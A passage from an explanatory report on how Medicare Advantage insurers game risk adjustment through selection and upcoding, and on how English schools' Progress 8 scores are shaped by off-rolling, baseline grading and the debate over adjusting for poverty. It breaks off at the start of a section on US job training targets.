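| Overpayment | 3 | 2 | −5 |
| Insurer's profit | 2 | 0 | −7 |
| Adjusted payment | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Overpayment | 0 | 3.5 | −3.5 |
| Insurer's profit | −1 | 1.5 | −5.5 |

Under the flat payment, the insurer targets healthy people, and the government overpays by 3 for each. If the insurer kept enrolling the same people after the adjustment, the overpayment would fall to zero and the adjustment would appear to work perfectly. Instead, the insurer switches to people whose cancer is in remission, and the overpayment rises to 3.5. The insurer's profit still falls from 2 to 1.5 because it spends more on finding these members. People in chemotherapy are unprofitable under both systems.

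The result depends on how much the two cancer patients differ in cost. If they cost 7 and 12 instead of 6 and 13, the payment is still 9.5 and the insurer still prefers the patient in remission, but the overpayment is only 2.5, so adjustment saves money. If they cost 8 and 11, the overpayment for the patient in remission is only 1.5, less than the 2 it takes to attract that patient, so the insurer has no reason to select. Adjustment backfires in this example only when the cheaper cancer patient's cost is more than 3 below the category average.

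Updating the formula can make the problem worse because the government re-estimates the weights from the people who remain in traditional Medicare. If half the patients in remission have left for private plans, the average cost of the remaining cancer patients is 10.7. The payment for cancer then rises from 9.5 to 10.7, and the overpayment for each patient in remission rises from 3.5 to 4.7. Brown and colleagues suggest cutting the payment for any disease whose patients start leaving traditional Medicare. That would mean choosing weights for the incentives they create instead of how well they predict costs.

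### Why there is more room for selection among sicker people

Real costs are more like 6 and 13 than 8 and 11. Most people with no recorded illness cost little, but the insurer is paid only about $3,500 a year for a person with a score of 0.5, so it can't make more than that even if the person never sees a doctor. Among people with the same serious diagnosis, some need a yearly check-up and others need months in hospital. The formula pays the same for that diagnosis whether a person has one claim or a hundred.

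Suppose that ten people in a low-scoring group cost an average of $4,000, with nine costing $3,000 each and one costing $13,000. An insurer paid that average for each person makes $1,000 on each of the nine if it avoids the expensive one. In a high-scoring group with an average of $20,000, nine people might cost $15,000 each and one $65,000, so avoiding the expensive one makes the insurer $5,000 on each of the others. In Medicare's actual data, avoiding the costliest tenth of people would have been worth more than $5,000 per person among those with a score of 2, and about $9,000 among those with a score of 5.

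Thomas Scully, who ran the Medicare agency from 2001 to 2003 and later worked in private equity, told a conference in 2011 that insurers now wanted to find "a $50,000 patient". He explained that "you can't make an $8,000 margin when Medicare is paying you $8,000".

Without refusing anyone, insurers can seek out people who cost less than the formula pays for them. Hispanic members cost about $1,200 less than the old payment, but after adjustment, those with a history of heart failure cost $3,500 less than the new payment. A plan could find this in its own claims data and aim its advertising at them. The formula also puts breast, prostate and bowel cancer in one category, although treating breast cancer costs about $1,900 a year less than treating prostate cancer. After 2003, women in that category became more likely to join private plans, while men did not.

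### What happened after 2004

Brown and colleagues tested their argument on a national survey of Medicare members from 1994 to 2006, which included about 1,500 moves from traditional Medicare to a private plan. They compared people who moved with people who stayed, before and after the change in payment. The study used each person's costs from their time in traditional Medicare, so the plans' care and record-keeping could not affect the results.

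The adjustment did part of what its designers wanted. Before 2004, people who joined plans had scores about 0.31 lower than people who stayed in traditional Medicare. Afterwards the gap narrowed by about a third, as plans avoided recorded illness less strongly. But the new members cost about $1,200 a year less than earlier members with the same scores, which offset the change. Joiners had cost $2,847 a year less than stayers before the reform, and the gap afterwards was $173 wider, a difference well within chance.

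Death rates showed a similar pattern for all members, including those who had been in a plan for years. Plan members were about 1.4 percentage points less likely to die in a given year than people in traditional Medicare, both before and after 2004. The old score accounted for about three quarters of that gap, and the new one for less than a third. Brown and colleagues convert the difference into an extra overpayment of $317 per member per year. Medicare also raised its payments across the board during those years, partly to soften the reform for insurers. With those raises included, the overpayment increased by $736 to $988.

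The evidence that plans moved from selecting between groups to selecting within them is stronger than the evidence that total overpayment rose. The $173 figure has a margin of error of about $1,400 either way, so the cost gap could have fallen or risen moderately. The period also covers only the transition to the new score, which counted for 30% of the formula in 2004, 50% in 2005 and 75% in 2006. Plans therefore didn't yet face its full incentives to take sick people and to look for cheap ones.

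Michael McWilliams, John Hsu and Joseph Newhouse reached a more favourable conclusion in a 2012 article in *Health Affairs*. They associated the new system with less selection, and found less of it in 2007 and 2008 than in 2004 to 2006. Brown and colleagues reply that Medicare's payments had become so generous by then that plans had less reason to select their members. Payments for an average member had risen from 108% of the cost in traditional Medicare to about 113%. In the three-person example, raising every payment by 20% lets an insurer earn 4.8 by taking all three people, but only 3.4 by taking just the patient in remission. Brown and colleagues also point out that MedPAC, using data on everyone in Medicare, found about the same degree of selection within scores in 2007 and 2008 as they had found earlier.

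Both explanations fit a fall in selection in those two years, because the full formula and the higher payments arrived together. Later figures give no sign that selection went away. MedPAC estimates that each year from 2015 to 2023, plan members' scores led Medicare to pay 9% to 11% more than the same people would have cost in traditional Medicare, before counting any effect of extra diagnoses. Over the same period, the share of people in private plans grew by more than half.

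### How to tell upcoding from selection

A plan's members may have high scores because they are sick or because the plan records more of their illnesses. An outsider can't tell which by comparing two plans' average scores. Geruso and Layton (2015), in *Upcoding*, solved this by looking at the average score of everyone with Medicare in a county, whether they had traditional Medicare or a private plan. A person's move from traditional Medicare to a private plan can change both groups' averages, but it changes the county's average only if that person's score changes.

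Suppose a county has 50 healthy people, who would score 0.6 in traditional Medicare, and 50 sick people, who would score 1.4. At first 20 of the healthy people are in private plans, and then 10 more join.

| Average score | 20% in private plans | 30% in private plans |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Medicare | 1.100 | 1.171 |
| Private plans, if they code alike | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Whole county, if they code alike | 1.000 | 1.000 |
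| Private plans, if they add 0.064 to each score | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Whole county, if they add 0.064 to each score | 1.013 | 1.019 |

Only healthy people join Medicare Advantage in this county, but this selection doesn't change the county's average score. Upcoding raises that average by 0.0064 when membership grows by ten percentage points. Dividing 0.0064 by 0.10 recovers the 0.064.

Geruso and Layton applied this to 3,128 counties from 2006 to 2011, when a new drug benefit and higher payments helped double national membership of private plans. Growth varied widely between counties. Where membership rose by ten points, the average score rose by 0.64 points a year later. The same person therefore scored about 6.4% higher in a private plan than in traditional Medicare. By the second year the difference was 8.7%.

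The timing is evidence against the explanation that a county's health worsened just as people joined plans. A new member's first-year score comes from diagnoses that doctors recorded the year before, when the person was usually still in traditional Medicare. Upcoding should therefore raise scores only after a delay, and scores did not move in the year people joined. Neither death rates among older people nor the number of new cancers in independent registries changed with membership. For real illness to produce a 6.4% rise in scores, about 39% of a county's Medicare members would have had to develop diabetes.

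The result also held up in a quite different test. Geruso and Layton followed about 45,000 people in Massachusetts as they moved from their previous insurance to Medicare at around 65. Before the move, the scores of those who chose a private plan and those who chose traditional Medicare followed parallel trends. Afterwards the private group's scores grew faster, and about three years later the gap had widened by around 10%. The traditional group included only people who had bought supplementary insurance, because the state's data did not cover the others.

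Scores were about 16% higher than in traditional Medicare in plans that belonged to hospitals or doctors' groups, and about 6% higher in other plans. An insurer that wants more diagnoses has to persuade doctors to record them. Some insurers pay doctors partly according to their patients' scores, which is easier when the insurer and the doctors belong to the same organisation. MedPAC describes newer evidence that fits this explanation. Two years after a family doctor joined a large corporate practice, the scores of the doctor's private-plan patients were 25% higher, but the patients used no more care, and scores based on their prescriptions did not rise.

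Without correction, upcoding on this scale would have cost about $10.2 billion a year, or $650 per member. In 2010, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began reducing all private-plan scores by 3.41%.

### Correct diagnoses can still cause overpayment

Defenders of Medicare Advantage say the plans record illness more completely than traditional Medicare does. They are partly right, because traditional Medicare pays most doctors by the procedure, which gives many of them little reason to list every illness. Geruso and Layton count the whole difference in recorded illness as upcoding, whether or not the extra diagnoses are true, because the weights come from traditional Medicare and are right only for people whose doctors record illness the way traditional Medicare's doctors do.

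Suppose that traditional Medicare covers 900 people who cost $5,000 a year each and 100 people with diabetes who cost $7,000 each. Doctors record the diabetes of only 50. The other 50 raise the average cost of people with no recorded diagnosis to $5,105, so the payment formula pays $5,105 for everybody and adds $1,895 for recorded diabetes. A private plan with 1,000 identical members records all 100 cases. It receives about $5.295 million for care that costs $5.2 million, so the government overpays by 1.8% even though every diagnosis is correct.

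Not all the extra diagnoses are correct, though. MedPAC cites a study by Oseran and colleagues that used laboratory results and medical records to check how common certain conditions were. Diabetes was more common among private-plan members than among people in traditional Medicare, but obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were not. Even so, another study found that private plans reported obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare did, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often.

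### The overpayment in 2026

MedPAC estimates that Medicare will pay private plans about $615 billion in 2026, $76 billion (14%) more than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare.

| Source of the difference in 2026 | Effect on payments | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Before selection and coding | −1% | −$3 billion |
| Selection | +11% | +$57 billion |
| Extra diagnoses, after the official reduction | +4% | +$22 billion |
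| Total | +14% | +$76 billion |

To measure selection, MedPAC takes people who moved from traditional Medicare to a private plan and compares what they cost before the move with what their scores predicted. It then estimates how the gap changes in later years. By its estimate, the average plan member in 2023 would have cost 91% of the predicted amount. Insurers did not necessarily cause this, since some people seldom go to the doctor for reasons unrelated to their health and may not mind a plan with a limited choice of doctors. The government overpays for such people regardless of why they joined.

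Critics of these figures object, among other things, that the official forecasts of traditional Medicare's costs include people with only hospital cover, who can't join a private plan and whose inclusion lowers the average. Leaving them out raised average spending by about 6% in 2023, so including them could make the overpayment look much larger than it is. But when MedPAC repeated its comparison for 2016 to 2023 with only the people who could have joined a plan, its estimate changed by no more than one percentage point in any year except 2020 and 2021, which the pandemic distorted. Other adjustments apparently offset the difference.

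Another objection is that people who switch to a private plan may not resemble those who choose one as soon as they qualify for Medicare. Two recent studies of people who joined directly found stronger selection than MedPAC found among switchers. The plans' price bids offer a separate check. If there were no selection or extra coding, the bids would imply that plans spend 28% less on medical care than traditional Medicare would. MedPAC's estimates imply a saving of 18%, and three recent studies found savings of 12% to 16%. If those studies are right, the overpayment may be slightly larger than 14%, though two of them used small and unrepresentative samples.

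Supporters of the plans also say the extra money pays for useful benefits. MedPAC agrees that most of it does, and stresses that the 14% is not an estimate of profit. In 2026 plans will receive an average of $222 per member per month for extras such as lower charges, dental care and glasses. But nobody knows how much members use some of these benefits, and people in traditional Medicare help pay for them. MedPAC estimates the cost at about $175 a year in higher premiums for each person with Medicare.

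### Removing the diagnoses that plans used most

The total was higher in 2023, at 21%. Most of the fall came from a revised formula called V28, which CMS phased in between 2024 and 2026. It removed diagnoses, such as angina, that private plans reported far more often than traditional Medicare did. Some contracts had reported diabetes with acute complications twice as often as traditional Medicare, so V28 gives diabetes the same weight with or without complications.

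MedPAC tested the change by scoring the same people in the 2024 data under both formulas. Private-plan scores were about 18% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare under the old formula, and about 9% higher under V28. Insurers that had coded most heavily generally lost the most, but the effect was uneven. Of three insurers that were each nearly 15% above traditional Medicare under the old formula, one dropped to 0.5% and another only to 11.8%. Plans also have time to learn which remaining diagnoses pay best, and MedPAC's projection for 2026 does not explicitly account for this.

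V28 may have replaced some upcoding with selection, as England's official death indicator did when it left out palliative care. People with diabetes cost more if it has caused complications. If the payment is the same either way, a plan does better with the mild cases, and the category now covers a wider range of costs. MedPAC's data on selection stop in 2023, the year before V28 began, so its figure of 11% for 2026 can't show whether this has happened.

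CMS also still cuts every private-plan score by the same percentage, now 5.9%, the minimum the law allows. MedPAC projects that scores will be about 10% too high in 2026 before the cut, so they would still be about 4% too high after it. A 9.3% cut would remove the overpayment from coding on average, but among the ten largest insurers in 2024, scores ranged from 8% below those of similar people in traditional Medicare to 20% above. A uniform cut underpays an insurer that codes like traditional Medicare and still lets a heavy coder profit from its coding.

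A percentage cut also does little to discourage insurers from adding diagnoses. If the cut reduces the payment for vascular disease from $3,620 to about $3,400, paying a chart reviewer to find it still costs far less. Insurers that don't pursue extra diagnoses lose members to those that do. MedPAC gives the example of two plans with the same patients and costs, one with an average score of 0.97 and the other, through greater coding effort, with 1.03. The higher-scoring plan can offer $52 a month in extra benefits, compared with $15 for the other plan and $49 for a plan with the top quality rating.

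### Chart reviews and home visits

Insurers add diagnoses mainly in two ways that traditional Medicare rarely or never uses. In a chart review, the insurer's staff or contractors search doctors' notes for illnesses that the doctors didn't put on their bills. In a health risk assessment, a nurse or doctor asks the member about their health, sometimes during a home visit that the insurer arranged.

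A chart review or an assessment could improve care if someone then treated the illness it found. MedPAC therefore counted the disease categories that appeared in a chart review or an assessment in 2022 but in no other doctor or hospital record that year. It found 9.0 million from chart reviews and 5.7 million from assessments. These diagnoses brought in about $34 billion in 2023, or 8% of all payments to private plans, and accounted for about half of the gap in coding. A diagnosis that no doctor acted on all year may be true, but it is weak evidence that the person will cost more.

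Several lawsuits claim that insurers used chart reviews to find new diagnoses but not to remove wrong ones. As with hospital death ratios, a one-sided search can mislead even if every added diagnosis is accurate. In this case, it leaves in the errors that favour the insurer.

In 2016 MedPAC recommended ignoring diagnoses that come only from health risk assessments and using two years of records instead of one, which would pick up more of the chronic illness that traditional Medicare misses. CMS would then correct for any remaining difference, perhaps by sorting insurers into high, medium and low coding groups. Congress has not replaced the uniform cut.

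### Audits

Medicare's rules require the medical record to support every diagnosis that raises a payment. CMS checks this in audits called risk-adjustment data validation. In audits of at least 30 contracts, government inspectors found no support for 70% of the diagnoses they checked. For strokes that appeared on a single doctor's record but on no hospital record, the figure was 96%. The inspectors chose types of diagnosis that were likely to be wrong, so these are not error rates for all diagnoses.

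Audits have recovered very little. For payments up to 2017, CMS audited about 5% of contracts a year, sampled 201 members in each, and could reclaim only what it had overpaid for those members. Audits of payments for 2007 covered 37 contracts and recovered $13.7 million. CMS did not audit payments for the next three years.

Suppose an insurer has 20,000 members with recorded illnesses, and unsupported diagnoses bring in an extra $1,000 for each, or $20 million. If CMS audits the contract, it reclaims $201,000 for the members in its sample. With a 5% chance of an audit, the insurer can expect to repay about $10,000. Under a 2023 CMS rule, the agency could apply the sample's error rate to all the members eligible for audit, and would reclaim the full $20 million.

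The insurer Humana sued, partly over an allowance that CMS had announced in 2012 and later dropped. Humana's argument has some force, because traditional Medicare's records also contain unsupported diagnoses, and the weights come from those records. Suppose diabetes adds $2,000 to a person's costs, but 20 of every 100 people recorded as diabetic in traditional Medicare don't have it. The formula then values a diabetes diagnosis at $1,600. An insurer that has to remove every wrong diagnosis receives $1,600 for each real diabetic but pays $2,000 for the added care. Missing diagnoses in traditional Medicare bias payments in the opposite direction, so a fair allowance would have to account for both kinds of error. In September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule because of how CMS had made it, without settling whether insurers deserve the allowance. CMS has appealed.

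In May 2025 the agency announced that it would widen its audits to every eligible contract, and it selected 355 contracts for its audit of 2019 payments. In November 2026 it proposed further changes. EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026) reports that these could bring in about $9 billion for each year of payments, by the agency's estimate. CMS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change or drop the plan.

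Even if all of that $9 billion came out of the $22 billion that MedPAC attributes to extra diagnoses, more than half would remain. An audit can remove a diagnosis that the medical record doesn't support, but not an accurate one that traditional Medicare would not have recorded. Audits also can't recover any of the $57 billion that comes from selection, because those members' records may be accurate.

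## School progress scores in England: prior attainment, pupils who leave, and poverty

English secondary schools have little control over the test scores that are the main basis for what is expected of them, unlike private Medicare plans, which report the diagnoses that set their own payments. Progress 8, the headline score for state secondary schools since 2016, compares each pupil's exam results at 16 with those of pupils across the country who had similar test scores at 11. Pupils take the earlier tests at primary school, and external markers grade them. A secondary school can still influence which pupils are enrolled when the government counts the results. Schools in poor areas can also object that a test score at 11 leaves out much of what makes their work hard.

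### From raw thresholds to Progress 8

The government first published league tables of secondary schools in 1992. The headline figure was the percentage of pupils with at least five good grades (A* to C) in their GCSEs, the exams that English pupils take at 16. Schools with able intakes ranked highest however well they taught. The threshold also made some pupils matter more to a school's results than others, because moving a pupil from a D to a C could raise the figure, while moving one from an F to a D or from a B to an A could not.

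The statisticians George Leckie and Harvey Goldstein describe the progress measures that came next in a 2017 history of the tables. "Value added" (2002 to 2005) compared pupils' results with the national average for pupils with the same earlier test scores. "Contextual value added" (2006 to 2010) also adjusted for background, including sex, ethnicity, first language, special educational needs and eligibility for free school meals, the usual marker of poverty in English schools. School staff identified most kinds of special need, so a school could in principle lower its expected results by identifying more pupils.

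The government that took office in 2010 scrapped contextual value added. It argued that the public found the measure hard to understand, that it predicted a school's future results less well than raw results did, and that expecting less progress from some groups of children was wrong in principle. The argument about prediction is weak. Raw results are easy to predict largely because a school's intake changes little from year to year, and the adjustment was meant to remove the effect of the intake. The argument from principle is more serious, and people still use it against adjusting for poverty.

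"Expected progress" (2011 to 2015) was the share of pupils who climbed at least three curriculum levels between 11 and 16, such as from Level 4 to a grade C. Pupils who scored highly at 11 were much more likely to do this, so the measure again favoured schools with able intakes. It also brought back the threshold problem, since a school gained nothing by improving the results of pupils who were certain to make three levels or had no chance of doing so.

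### Progress 8 for one pupil and one school

Progress 8 starts from Attainment 8, the sum of a pupil's points in eight subject slots. GCSE grades now run from 9 down to 1, and each grade is worth that many points. Maths counts double, and so does English if the pupil takes both language and literature, so the total has the weight of ten subjects. The pupil's score is then

Progress 8 = (Attainment 8 − national average for pupils with the same scores at 11) / 10

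The Department for Education's 2026 consultation on reforming the measure, *Key stage 4 performance measures and targeted RISE extension*, gives the example of a pupil with a weak start, here called Pupil A.

| Subject | Grade | Points |
|---|---|---|
| English language (no literature, so not doubled) | 3 | 3 |
| Maths (doubled) | 4 | 8 |
| Combined science (two slots) | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| History | 1 | 1 |
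| Design and technology | 1 | 1 |
| Technical award in sport | Merit | 5.5 |
| Eighth slot | empty | 0 |
| Attainment 8 | | 24.5 |

The department gives Pupil A a Progress 8 score of −0.05, which implies that pupils nationally with the same starting point averaged about 25.0. Pupil A did a twentieth of a grade per subject worse than they did on average.

A school's score is the average over its pupils. Suppose a tiny school has Pupil A and four others.

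| Pupil | National average for the same start | Attainment 8 | Progress 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.0 | 24.5 | −0.05 |
| B | 40.0 | 46.0 | +0.60 |
| C | 48.0 | 45.0 | −0.30 |
| D | 55.0 | 62.0 | +0.70 |
| E | 65.0 | 63.0 | −0.20 |
| School | | | +0.15 |

The school's pupils did 0.15 of a grade per subject better than similar pupils elsewhere. The department recalculates the national averages from each year's results, so if every school improved equally, no school's score would change.

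An empty slot counts as zero. About 15% of pupils leave at least one slot empty, but this rises to 33% of pupils with low scores at 11, and 49% of those who also have special educational needs. Many of these pupils will have negative scores however well they do in the subjects they take, which gives a school a reason to want them to leave before the count.

### Low starting scores in primary schools

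Progress 8's baseline is hard to push down because secondary schools, which would benefit from low scores at 11, have no part in the tests, and primary schools want the scores to be high. The primary schools' own progress measure, which ran from age 7 to age 11, has had no such check. From 2003 a school's own teachers decided the grades at 7, and a lower grade made the child's progress by 11 look greater.

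Suppose that children graded "expected standard" at age 7 average 104 points in the tests at 11, and children graded "greater depth" average 110. A borderline child who scores 107 counts as +3 with the lower grade and −3 with the higher one. If a class of 30 has five such children, giving them all the lower grade instead of the higher one raises the school's average progress score by one point.

Some English children go to one primary school from 5 to 11, while others go to an infant school until 7 and then a junior school. Grades at 7 are an infant school's final results but the starting point for measuring a primary school's progress, so infant schools gain from high grades and primaries from low ones. FFT Education Datalab's *We worry about teachers inflating results* (2015) compared the two systems. When outside markers graded the tests at 7, infant schools scored only slightly higher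 than primaries. After teachers took over the grading, the gap widened sharply. Yet children made about the same progress from 5 to 11 in both systems, so the infant schools were probably not teaching much better, nor the junior schools much worse. When an infant school became part of a primary, its apparent advantage faded.

That change after a merger is good evidence that incentives affect grades, since the gap closed when the incentive changed. It doesn't show which grades were right, because the infant schools could just as easily have been marking up as the primaries marking down. Datalab mostly blames the primaries, whose teachers became especially reluctant to award the top level. It doesn't call this cheating, because judging a seven-year-old is highly subjective and teachers who also work with eleven-year-olds may expect more of a pupil at the top level.

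The education magazine Tes reported that a later Datalab analysis, of about 100,000 pupils at 2,400 schools, found infant schools more likely than primaries to judge a child with the same test score at 7 to be working at greater depth. This difference in judgement also distorts measures of progress at 16. FFT Education Datalab's *Why do pupils who went to infant and first schools appear to* (2018) looked at pupils from infant and first schools, who seem to fall behind by 16 when measured against their grades at 7, although their exam results are very slightly better than those of other pupils. It suggested calculating separate progress measures for junior schools and all-through primaries, so that each school would be compared with others that have a similar baseline.

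An earlier baseline would also help. FFT Education Datalab found that using teachers' assessments at 5 would bring junior schools' scores closer to primaries' scores, but these assessments predict results at 11 less well, and a junior school would take credit or blame for years when its pupils were elsewhere. Since 2021 children have taken a short assessment when they start school, and their teachers do not see the numerical scores, which makes deliberate low marking harder. But the primary progress scores that the department planned to bring back in December 2026 still relied on schools' own grades, for children who were 7 in 2022.

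### Pupils who leave before the count

A secondary school's Progress 8 score covers the pupils on its roll in January of their final year. Suppose a school has 180 pupils with an average score of 0.00, and five of them are heading for −2.5 each. If those five leave before January, the average of the other 175 is +0.07. If the school had 13 such pupils and they all left, the average would be +0.19. Under the old threshold measure, a school gained equally from losing any pupil who would miss the threshold, but under Progress 8 it gains most from losing the pupils with the lowest scores. The department reduced this incentive in 2018 by limiting how negative a single pupil's score can be. This keeps the pupil in the count, whereas New York excluded patients in shock altogether.

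Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, defines off-rolling as a school removing a pupil without a formal permanent exclusion, or encouraging a parent to remove them, mainly in the school's interests rather than the pupil's. Ofsted (2019) adds that a lawful exclusion is not off-rolling, and neither is a move that everyone agrees is best for the pupil. Because the definition, which Tes quotes, depends on motive, the same kind of transfer can be acceptable in one case and off-rolling in another.

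Ofsted looked for off-rolling by comparing the school census in January of Year 10, when pupils are 14 or 15, with the census a year later. Between 2016 and 2017 about 19,000 pupils left their schools, and about half did not reappear at another state school. The Tes article *High ‘off-rolling’ identified by Ofsted at 300 schools* reports that 2,900 schools lost at least one pupil and that 560 lost significantly more than Ofsted's model predicted. Ofsted's *Off-rolling* (2019) repeated the comparison for the next year and counted over 20,000 leavers. About 340 schools had exceptional numbers of leavers for two years running, up from about 300.

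According to Schools Week's *Ofsted’s off-rolling analysis reveals 13% spike in schools with ‘exceptional’ pupil movement*, those 340 schools accounted for 22% of the leavers, about 13 each, and three fifths of the 300 schools on the earlier list were also on the new one. This overlap suggests lasting habits or circumstances at these schools, but some of it is automatic, because each list covers two consecutive years and the two lists share one of them.

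For *Unexplained pupil exits* (2019), the Education Policy Institute, a think tank, flagged every pupil who left a school between terms, set aside the exits that probably had a family cause, and investigated the rest. Among pupils due to finish in 2017, it found 55,300 unexplained exits by 49,100 pupils, or 8.1% of the year group. Education Business' *Thousands leave school system for unknown reasons* gives 7.2% for those due to finish in 2014. The Independent's *Nearly 50,000 children disappear from schools without explanation, study finds* reports that 330 schools accounted for 23% of the exits, which affected a third of pupils in social care, a seventh of disadvantaged pupils and an eighth of black pupils.

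Neither set of figures is an estimate of off-rolling. Ofsted's includes pupils whose families moved house, emigrated, or chose private school or home education. The institute tried to remove family moves, but its figures still include pupils who went to a better placement elsewhere. In a later report, it found unexplained exits by more than 60,000 Year 11 pupils over five years. According to Tes, the institute said it could not conclusively call these off-rolling because the data do not show whether a move was good for the pupil. The Department for Education made the same point in reply to the first study, and said that removing pupils because of their academic results is illegal (FE News' *Thousands of pupils in England routinely removed from schools*). A teaching union sponsored the institute's research.

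The pupils who leave are often those whom a school would expect to lower its score, which may be a sign of gaming. But a school might also want to lose pupils who are disruptive or expensive to support, and it would then pick many of the same children even if there were no league table. A sharper test would be whether pupils with poor prospects leave more often just before the January count than just after it.

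League tables could instead divide each pupil's result among the schools that taught them, in proportion to the time spent at each, a method that Education Datalab has explored. A pupil who left at the end of Year 10 would have spent 12 of the 15 terms between 11 and 16 at the first school, so that school would keep 80% of the result. The school that took the pupil in would get only 20%, so it would have less reason to refuse the pupil. The method would still need a rule for pupils who leave the state system and have no exam results to divide. Scoring them as zero would penalise schools when families emigrate, but leaving them out would reward schools for pushing pupils out of the state system altogether.

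### Whether to adjust for poverty

Progress 8 does not adjust for poverty, ethnicity or special needs. Leckie and Goldstein (2018), in *Should we adjust for pupil background in school value-added models?*, recalculated schools' scores to adjust for pupil background. About a fifth of schools moved more than 500 places in the national ranking, and about 40% of the schools that the government classed as underperforming would not have been classed that way. Schools' scores are close together near the middle of the table, where a 500-place difference may amount to only about a sixth of a grade per subject, so the changes in classification matter more than the changes in rank.

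Adjustment does not help every school with many poor pupils. It reduced London's lead, partly because many of the city's pupils belong to ethnic groups that make fast progress after 11. Some children are still learning English when they sit the tests at 11, so their scores understate their ability and their later progress looks exceptional. The department estimates that about 31% of pupils with English as an additional language and low scores at 11 would no longer count as low-scoring if it used their maths result wherever that was higher.

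Supporters and opponents of adjusting Progress 8 for poverty agree that poorer pupils get lower grades at 16, on average, than other pupils with the same scores at 11. Supporters add that much of this gap comes from outside school, for example from crowded homes, poor health and the lack of paid tutors, and that a school should answer only for what it can control. If they are right on both points, Progress 8 marks schools down for teaching poorer pupils. Leckie and Goldstein conclude that it is likely to reward and punish the wrong schools. If teachers then avoid schools with low scores, the pupils there are disadvantaged further.

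Opponents of adjusting for poverty deny that the gap between poor pupils and others lies mostly outside the school's control. An adjusted score compares poor pupils with other poor pupils, so a school whose poor pupils do as badly as poor pupils elsewhere looks average. If schools across the country serve poor pupils badly, the model attributes the resulting low scores to the pupils' poverty. A hospital model makes the same mistake if it adjusts for a cardiac arrest that the hospital caused. Opponents also think teachers will treat a low predicted result as good enough, which was the government's objection in 2010.

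Progress 8 already expects far less of some pupils than others, so the objection that adjusting for poverty lowers expectations is too broad by itself. The measure compares Pupil A with an average of 25 points and Pupil E with an average of 65, and poor children are more likely to be in A's position. Opponents of the adjustment can reply that a secondary school did not cause a pupil's low score at 11 but may well cause slow progress afterwards. The dispute is then about how much of the later gap schools cause.

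Suppose two schools of equal size have these results.

| | School X | School Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pupils who are poor | 20% | 60% |
| Average Progress 8, better-off pupils | +0.16 | +0.03 |
| Average Progress 8, poor pupils | −0.14 | −0.27 |
| School's Progress 8 | +0.10 | −0.15 |

Poor pupils score 0.30 lower than better-off pupils at both schools. If Y had X's mix of pupils, its score would be −0.03, so the mix explains about half of the 0.25 difference between the schools. A supporter of adjustment can say that the 0.30 gap comes from home, and that Y's remaining shortfall of 0.13 arises because its poor pupils are poorer than X's or because classes with many struggling pupils are harder to teach. An opponent can say that the gap arises because both schools put poor pupils in lower sets with weaker teachers, and that Y's remaining shortfall is due to worse teaching. Both accounts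 fit every number in the table.

More pupils or a better regression would not separate the effects of poverty from those of teaching, because the records contain no measure of teaching quality apart from the results. If poor children all went to some schools and better-off children to others, it would not even be possible to compare the two groups within a school. Evidence from outside the score could help, such as lotteries for places at oversubscribed schools, which send similar children to different schools by chance.

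Until there is enough such evidence, whether to adjust for poverty depends on which mistake does more harm. If a low score leads to sanctions, ignoring poverty risks punishing good teachers in poor areas, but if it leads to extra help, adjusting for poverty risks withholding that help from pupils who are falling behind, whatever the cause. As a partial compromise for exam results, the 2026 consultation proposes showing, alongside Progress 8, how each school's disadvantaged pupils compare with both disadvantaged and better-off pupils nationally. Readers could then see whether a school does well for its poor pupils and how far they still are behind better-off pupils.

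### The unfinished reform

The government cancelled the tests at 11 in 2020 and 2021, so pupils who took GCSEs in 2025 and 2026 have no starting score for Progress 8. Ministers have been redesigning the measure and want to end the privileged place of the English Baccalaureate, a group of academic subjects that the government promoted from 2010. The share of state pupils taking at least one arts GCSE has since fallen from 47.2% to 38.8%, according to Ware (2026), in *Arts education leaders welcome overhaul of England’s school curriculum*.

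The department promised a decision for summer 2026 but missed that date. Ware describes the latest version, of 30 November, which would count English, maths and science plus four other subjects. Those four could not all come from just one of these groups: languages; creative subjects; technical and vocational courses; or humanities and social sciences. Critics fear that humanities will take a "significant hit", and Kenney (2026), in *DfE to ‘carefully monitor’ progress 8 reforms, minister says*, reports that the schools minister promised to watch the effects. The change is still a proposal, and the National Governance Association's *Government announces new-look national curriculum* (2026) notes a last chance to comment. The department has planned to apply the new measure first to GCSEs sat in 2029.

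The February consultation also proposed a second score for pupils with low results at 11, based on whichever number of subjects, from three upwards, gives the best result. Pupil A scores 18.5 points in five subjects, 4.64 more than similar pupils, and the two grade 1s would no longer lower the result. A school could let such a pupil try a hard subject without risk to this score, though it could also offer fewer subjects without penalty. These pupils would still count in Progress 8, so a school would still have some reason to want them to leave.

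Another proposal would make the labels on schools less reliable. At present a school is labelled "average" if its score could plausibly be zero once chance is allowed for. The department wants instead to rank schools and divide them into equal groups, perhaps fifths. Suppose that pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 1.25 and schools' scores a standard deviation of 0.4. A truly average school with 30 pupils in the year would land in the top or bottom fifth by chance about one year in seven, while one with 240 pupils almost never would. The department also plans to show three years of scores and the number of pupils, which will help people who read more than the label.

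The missing scores have also brought back a raw threshold. The department proposed that from January 2027 schools with an average Attainment 8 below 35, or about 3.5 points per subject, would have to accept help from its improvement teams. A progress measure would replace the threshold a year later. The department argued that the threshold was low enough to catch only schools that clearly needed help, and its proposal would have let advisers waive the requirement where a school was doing well with a difficult intake. Dyson (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Low-attaining schools won't be forced into RISE scheme*, that ministers had made the help voluntary, so a school unfairly caught by the threshold can now decline it.

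## Job training programmes: adjusted targets and the gap between results and benefit

The targets for American job training agencies in the 1980s and 1990s allowed for poverty and race, which Progress 8 leaves out. The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 paid for classroom courses, subsidised training with employers and help with job hunting for people on low incomes. More than 620 local agencies ran the programme. They could choose whom to serve far more freely than a school or a hospital can, because they had money for only 1% to 3% of the eligible population each year. Under the law, they were to serve people who "can benefit from, and are most in need of" training, two aims that may conflict.

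### A target that moves with the trainees

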